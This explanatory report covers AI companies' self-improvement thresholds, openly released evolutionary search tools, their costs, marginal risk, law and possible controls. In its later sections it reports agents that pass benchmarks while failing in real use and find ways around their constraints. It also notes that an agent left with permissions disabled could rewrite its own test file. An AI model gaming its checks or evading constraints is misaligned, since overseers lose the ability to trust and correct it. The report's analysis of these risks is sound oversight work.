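The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether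 or not it plans to release the model. This difference matters because a company can use a model in a research loop long before releasing it.

OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, but wrote that the older framework remains the foundation. The older framework also covers hacking, and OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in a model newer than GPT-5.6. If the company applied the same standard to self-improvement, serious doubt about whether a model had crossed the threshold would be enough to trigger it, even without proof.

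Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. The policy's third version sets the threshold for AI research at the point where AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic later clarified the wording because readers could take it to mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. These can differ greatly when chips limit the number of experiments. The policy relies heavily on published risk reports and sets rules for when outsiders review them and what they can see. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the company this year dropped its promise to pause unsafe development and removed important triggers related to self-improvement.

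The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and a higher one for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. The framework calls for tighter security around the model's weights at both thresholds. The company also reviews a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before release. For advanced research capabilities, it does so before large-scale internal use as well.

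### How close Anthropic is

Anthropic may be the closest to its threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an outside assessment published on November 5 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. This is stronger evidence of acceleration than any published evolutionary loop has provided, whereas Google found that its own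 research had not significantly sped up.

A doubling by METR's measure doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which applies only to progress attributable to AI. If AI accounts for 60% of the increase from 1 to 2, for example, AI alone would make progress 1.6 times as fast, and other causes, such as more computing power, would account for the rest. The policy also compares progress with an earlier period than METR does. If progress was already faster in 2024 and 2025 than in the years before, the speedup relative to the policy's baseline would be larger than METR's figure.

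### Loops that leave the weights unchanged

None of the companies' definitions depends on whether a system edits its own code. A loop that rewrites its harness hundreds of times stays below the thresholds if it has little effect on the pace of research. The published loops, such as AlphaEvolve, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, seem far below them.

The definitions don't require a change in weights either. A better harness that doubled the pace of research with the same model would count under any threshold based on acceleration. OpenAI's framework also covers agent systems that substantially extend what its AI can do, including important ones that only its staff use.

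The timing of tests is a bigger problem. Companies usually assess a model around its launch, while a loop can go on improving the harness for months. For example, a test of Gemini 3 Flash in AIDE₀ would not have shown how much better the model does on contest problems when it runs in AIDE₈₅. Companies could fix this by repeating the test whenever a harness improves by more than a set amount.

### Critics, companies and missing evidence

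Outsiders can rarely check how companies apply these policies. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the evidence on automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies. In October, the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described a new report as a rare look at how companies are working toward self-improving AI.

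*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay, points out that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks but not for self-improvement. It mainly proposes that independent bodies decide when a model has crossed a threshold, because OpenAI has a financial interest in continuing. The METR assessment shows that outsiders can review a company's research. But Anthropic redacted some of the material, and a reviewer who depends on the company's data can't easily tell what is missing.

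Companies are also giving AI more of the work. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic's figure for the share of research work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Piper argues that human oversight will shrink under the companies' own plans, in which people will eventually do little more than read the results and reports that AI systems produce. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who co-wrote a paper on the possibility of very rapid AI progress, told Fortune that companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*).

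Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and isn't inevitable, but could make people more likely to lose control of AI systems. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company wants AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. The Future of Life Institute responds that Anthropic should stop first and then push for laws that make its competitors do the same. They disagree largely about whether one company can stop alone. A company that does so may only fall behind less careful rivals, but no company will stop if each waits for the others.

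OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that the public needs to understand how AI drives research inside the leading labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers how much its researchers use coding agents, how they spend their time, how many experiments they run and how much code changes. These figures help outsiders judge how fast the work is going, but to judge how well people oversee it, they would also need to know what share of the AI-written changes a person reads before they take effect, and how often someone has had to reverse one.

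## Open release of evolutionary search tools

A company's policies apply only to the loops it runs. Outsiders can download similar loops for free, change them and run them without telling anyone. The added risk depends on what people could have done without the download, and on how hard it is to get the language model, test and computing power a loop needs.

### What anyone can download

Google announced AlphaEvolve on May 14, 2025, and kept its code private. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository of an open copy, OpenEvolve, to the next day. The project's announcement, *OpenEvolve* (2025), followed on May 20 and reported a packing of 26 circles whose radii add up to 2.634, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635. The sum started at 1.87 and had reached about 2.32 by generation 100. To get past a plateau, the developer changed the prompt to suggest optimization techniques,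 and the final program used a standard numerical optimizer.

| Tool | Published | Terms | What the loop changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | May 2025 | Apache 2.0 license | Any code with an automatic score |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | May 2025 | Public code and experiment logs | The harness of a coding agent |
| ShinkaEvolve | September 2025 | Apache 2.0 license | Any code with an automatic score |
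| SkyDiscover (AdaEvolve and EvoX) | 2026 | Open source | Any code with an automatic score; EvoX also changes its own search strategy |
| autoresearch | March 2026 | MIT license | Training code for a small language model |
| AlphaEvolve | On general sale since July 2026 | Paid service, closed code | The parts of a program that the customer marks |

The Apache and MIT licenses let anyone use, change and sell the software, as long as they keep the copyright notices. Neither license restricts what the software can be used for or requires people to publish their changes.

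Researchers have already applied some of these tools to AI itself. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* describes a search for a better formula for training mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network. After 30 rounds, the search found a formula that beat a leading existing one by an average of 1.73% across seven benchmarks.

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) reduces the loop to three files. One contains the data preparation and the test, one contains the training code, and one contains instructions that a person writes. A coding agent changes the training code, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. The loop has no archive, so it is sequential refinement.

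AlphaEvolve was in private preview until July 9, 2026, when Google put it on general sale. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that the evaluator runs on the customer's own machines. The customer's software requests new candidates from Google, tests them and sends back the scores. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, tested its candidates on its Frontier supercomputer. The retailer Coolblue reduced its forecasting error by over 5% in only 200 rounds, while Klarna tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Customers can therefore use AlphaEvolve on their own problems, but they can't inspect or change the search.

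### What a run costs

The documentation for *OpenEvolve* version 0.4.0 from September 2026 (Sharma, 2025) estimates the cost of one round with several models. The last column shows those estimates multiplied by 100.

| Model | One round | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.01–0.05 | $1–5 |
| o3-mini | $0.03–0.12 | $3–12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.08–0.30 | $8–30 |
| o3 | $0.15–0.60 | $15–60 |

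Other tools cost about the same. Gideoni and colleagues put the cost of ShinkaEvolve's published 150-round circle-packing run at about $12. Their own $20 runs of ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours each. SkyDiscover's *EvoX* reports getting past a plateau on the Heilbronn problem for less than $5, while runs of other open tools cost $15 or more and did not get past it.

These figures cover small programs that a computer can score quickly. Searches over whole agents cost far more: the Darwin Gödel Machine's run cost $22,000. The figures also leave out human work. Sharma calls the standing instructions to the model arguably the most important part of the setup. The documentation advises users to run 20 to 50 rounds, note where the search gets stuck, and rewrite the instructions before trying again. SkyDiscover's *AdaEvolve* adjusts its own search settings and needs only a model name and a number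 of rounds, but someone still has to write the evaluator.

Sharma describes runs on local models as "nearly free after setup". That is true of small models, such as the 7-billion-weight Code Llama in the documentation's example, but a leading open model needs much more hardware. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, and storing them at one byte each would take 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

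### Why release might add little risk

Researchers often judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk with the release minus the risk without it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A model adds little risk if it only helps people do what they can already do easily with other tools. One can make the same argument about an evolutionary search harness.

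The case for open release assumes that the search loop is easy to write, and the evidence for this is strong. OpenEvolve appeared within days of AlphaEvolve, although Google had published no code, and autoresearch has only three files that matter. A language model good enough to be useful inside such a loop can probably also write one on request. Keeping the code secret would therefore have delayed skilled people very little.

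A ready-made tool may still help people who would not have built their own, and the risk it adds could grow over time even if the code stays the same. Suppose 100 groups have everything else they need for a dangerous search, and 95 of them can write the loop themselves. Publishing the loop raises the number of groups that can run the search from 95 to 100, or about 5%. If models and chips later become so cheap that 1,000 groups have the other inputs, and only 400 of them can write the loop, the same release raises the number from 400 to 1,000, or 150%.

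The argument also assumes that an elaborate search loop does little better than a simple one. Most comparisons with best-of-N sampling and refinement support this for evolving single programs on small budgets. Gideoni and colleagues' two baselines each fit in one Python file and have at most three settings of their own, whereas ShinkaEvolve has tens. The assumption is weaker for agents that rewrite their own code, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive beat a greedy search, though in few runs.

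The evidence on loops also doesn't cover the agents they produce. Finding an agent may take thousands of dollars of testing, but anyone who copies it gets the improvement without paying for the search. With AIDE₈₅, for example, a cheap model scored higher in contests than a much stronger model did in the starting harness. Publishing an agent like that could add more risk than publishing the loop that found it.

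The last premise is that the scarce inputs are the evaluator, the computing power and the model. Good evaluators are hard to write for many scientific and business problems, but much easier to write for improving AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine's repository includes instructions for downloading its two benchmarks, and autoresearch comes with its test. Hacking is also easy to evaluate, because a program can check whether an attack works. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes.

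Computing power still limits searches that train or test large models. However, Sakana AI opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement because it believes self-improving systems can work with modest computing power. Its main evidence is efficient searches such as ShinkaEvolve's 150 rounds of circle packing, which improved a program for one problem rather than a system that develops AI. If Sakana is right about self-improvement, a shortage of chips will offer less protection than it does now.

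### Open models a few months behind

Whether the language model is scarce depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

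Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

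However, the loops in the published studies don't need the latest model. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved its agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best one also worked well with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. People with enough hardware could therefore repeat the experiment without any company's permission, and with a stronger model than the original researchers had. Suitable models are still scarce for work at the frontier, but no longer for repeating the self-editing experiments of 2025.

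### Releases that nobody can take back

The replies to the low-risk argument concern what happens after publication. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the release of open weights irreversible, and so is the release of code. Sharma could delete OpenEvolve's repository but not other people's copies, and the permissions in the Apache license are irrevocable under its terms. Irreversibility makes a mistake permanent but not more likely or more serious, so it is a strong reason for caution only if the release could add substantial risk at some point.

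An open release can't be undone, and this matters more because the models inside the loop keep changing. The framework for open-weight risk warns that a comparison on release day doesn't show how much harm a release could later cause, and it recommends predefined triggers for new evaluations. For a harness, the release of a much stronger open model would be an obvious trigger. A new evaluation could still warn model developers and people who defend computer systems.

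Critics can also point out that no AI company sees what people run on their own machines. OpenEvolve works with local models, and Semafor notes that people can remove the guardrails of open-weight models. A company that provides a closed model can at least read the prompts and suspend an account, but a loop's requests look much like ordinary programming, and the evaluator that reveals the purpose of a search may stay on the user's computer. People who can't afford their own hardware can rent access to an open model from a hosting company, which could in principle monitor them. The harness has little effect on whether a company can monitor a search, since the same copy of OpenEvolve can send its prompts to Google or to a machine in the user's office.

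Finally, improvements to open tools spread. UC Berkeley researchers built a common interface that lets users describe a problem once and run it with GEPA, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve or the researchers' own newer tools. The latest version of OpenEvolve lets users replace its rules for admitting, archiving and moving candidates. SkyDiscover reports that AdaEvolve and EvoX beat the older open tools across more than 200 tasks when each tool generated 100 candidates. But the tools may have used different numbers of tokens to generate those candidates, and rankings like this one are unstable. Nobody has shown that these improvements add up to a large gain in what outsiders can do.

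Researchers have not directly measured the marginal risk of these harnesses. Even for open-weight models, according to the risk framework, most evaluations do not systematically compare a release with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that it is unclear how much more risk such models pose than closed ones. A useful experiment would be to give several teams the same open model, budget and task, but let only half of them use the published harnesses. If the other teams wrote their own loops and did about as well, the argument that releasing the harnesses adds little risk would have much better support.

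### What open code let outsiders check

Most independent evidence about evolutionary search comes from tools with public code. EvoTrace could record every step of its runs because the four frameworks it used were open. Public code also let Oved and colleagues see that AdaEvolve's record score, which would have looked like a breakthrough on its own, came from skipping transactions.

Other studies have also challenged some of the developers' claims. Sakana AI reported that a harness evolved by ShinkaEvolve for competition mathematics carried over to problems from other years. Gideoni and colleagues retested it and found that a simple majority vote did better. Sebastian Risi, one of the three researchers, works at Sakana AI, and Yonatan Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there, so the company supported research that weakened the case for its product. Sakana AI also reported limited overfitting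 on programming contests. In EvoTrace, two of six ShinkaEvolve runs overfitted, but six runs are too few to settle the question.

Public code isn't always enough to repeat a result. OpenEvolve fixes its random choices with a seed, and according to its documentation, this makes runs exactly reproducible across machines. But a seed can't remove variation from a model's servers, so outsiders also need the recorded outputs, which Zhang and colleagues published for the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments. These records help with oversight, but they could also help someone copy the agents' improvements.

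### What the developers say about safety

The developers' warnings vary a great deal. Zhang and colleagues warn in their repository that the system runs untrusted code written by a model. They consider openly malicious behavior highly unlikely with the models they used, but say the code could still be destructive because of the models' limited ability or alignment. Anyone who uses the repository accepts these risks. Sakana AI, which worked with them, adds that all edits and tests took place in isolated environments, under human supervision and with strict limits on web access. The released code includes the Docker setup for isolation, but people who download it have to provide any supervision themselves.

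Sakana AI's announcement of ShinkaEvolve a few months later contains no comparable discussion of risk. It presents open release as a way to make discovery cheaper and more accessible. OpenEvolve's documentation includes "critical safety rules" in a sample prompt for GPU code, but these rules are meant to preserve function names and keep the calculation correct. Running OpenEvolve in Docker, which can isolate it from the rest of the system, is optional.

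Karpathy instructs users to start a coding agent in the project's folder and "disable all permissions". This most likely means turning off requests for a person's approval, since the agent is supposed to work through the night. The test file is marked as off limits, but it is in the same folder as the code the agent edits, so an agent with full access could change it unless the user made it read-only. Karpathy does limit the agent's task to a single file, partly so people can review the changes.

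When Sakana AI announced its new laboratory, it reported seeing self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in actual use, and agents that find ways around their constraints. The company calls these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement and promises to publish openly.

### European and American law

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use and has separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenEvolve contains no model, but it may count as an AI system when connected to one. The Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they fall under its rules on prohibited practices, high-risk uses or transparency. Improving code is not in itself a high-risk use. A company that evolves a program to screen job applicants has to meet the high-risk requirements for that program, but the Act doesn't require the developers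 of a free, open-source tool to help it. AlphaEvolve doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption because Google sells it and keeps the code closed, but Google's main duties probably concern the Gemini models it uses.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Rewriting a harness involves no training, so it adds nothing to this total, however much it improves what the system can do.

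State laws in the United States also rely on training compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses a similar approach. Publishing a search tool doesn't make someone a developer under either law. One of autoresearch's five-minute runs on an H100 chip performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations, less than one 300-millionth of California's threshold.

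Many of the open models that people could use in a loop are also below the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. Newer open models may have crossed the European threshold, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it. But a person who runs an evolutionary loop at home with one of these older models probably has no duties specific to self-improvement under any of these laws. California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A loop inside such a company can therefore be subject to rules that don't apply to the same loop outside it.

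### Where control remains possible

The most direct way to control these tools is to control access to the strongest models. A company can refuse suspicious requests, limit how many an account can send, and close accounts. Google can see more of what users do with AlphaEvolve, because its service writes every candidate and receives every score. These controls work only until an open model catches up, which currently takes a few months. Preventing that would require limits on releasing weights, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

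Governments that want to limit self-improvement by controlling chips would have to focus on large searches, such as loops that train large models or test thousands of agents. These need data centers, whose owners can ask customers what they are doing. Governments would have to accept that smaller searches, such as a five-minute experiment on a single chip, will go unseen.

Developers of evolutionary search tools could release them with isolation, a protected evaluator and a full record of edits turned on by default. These defaults wouldn't stop someone determined to remove them, but they would protect ordinary users from accidents. Developers could also publish the search loop and its records while holding back an unusually capable evolved agent until others have tested it. Outsiders would then be less able to check the results, unless the developers gave selected reviewers access.

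The lag between closed and open models also gives companies time to prepare. Before releasing a new model, a company could run it in the best public harnesses and measure how much the harnesses improve its hacking or research skills. The results would be an estimate of what anyone with enough hardware might be able to do with an open model about four months later.
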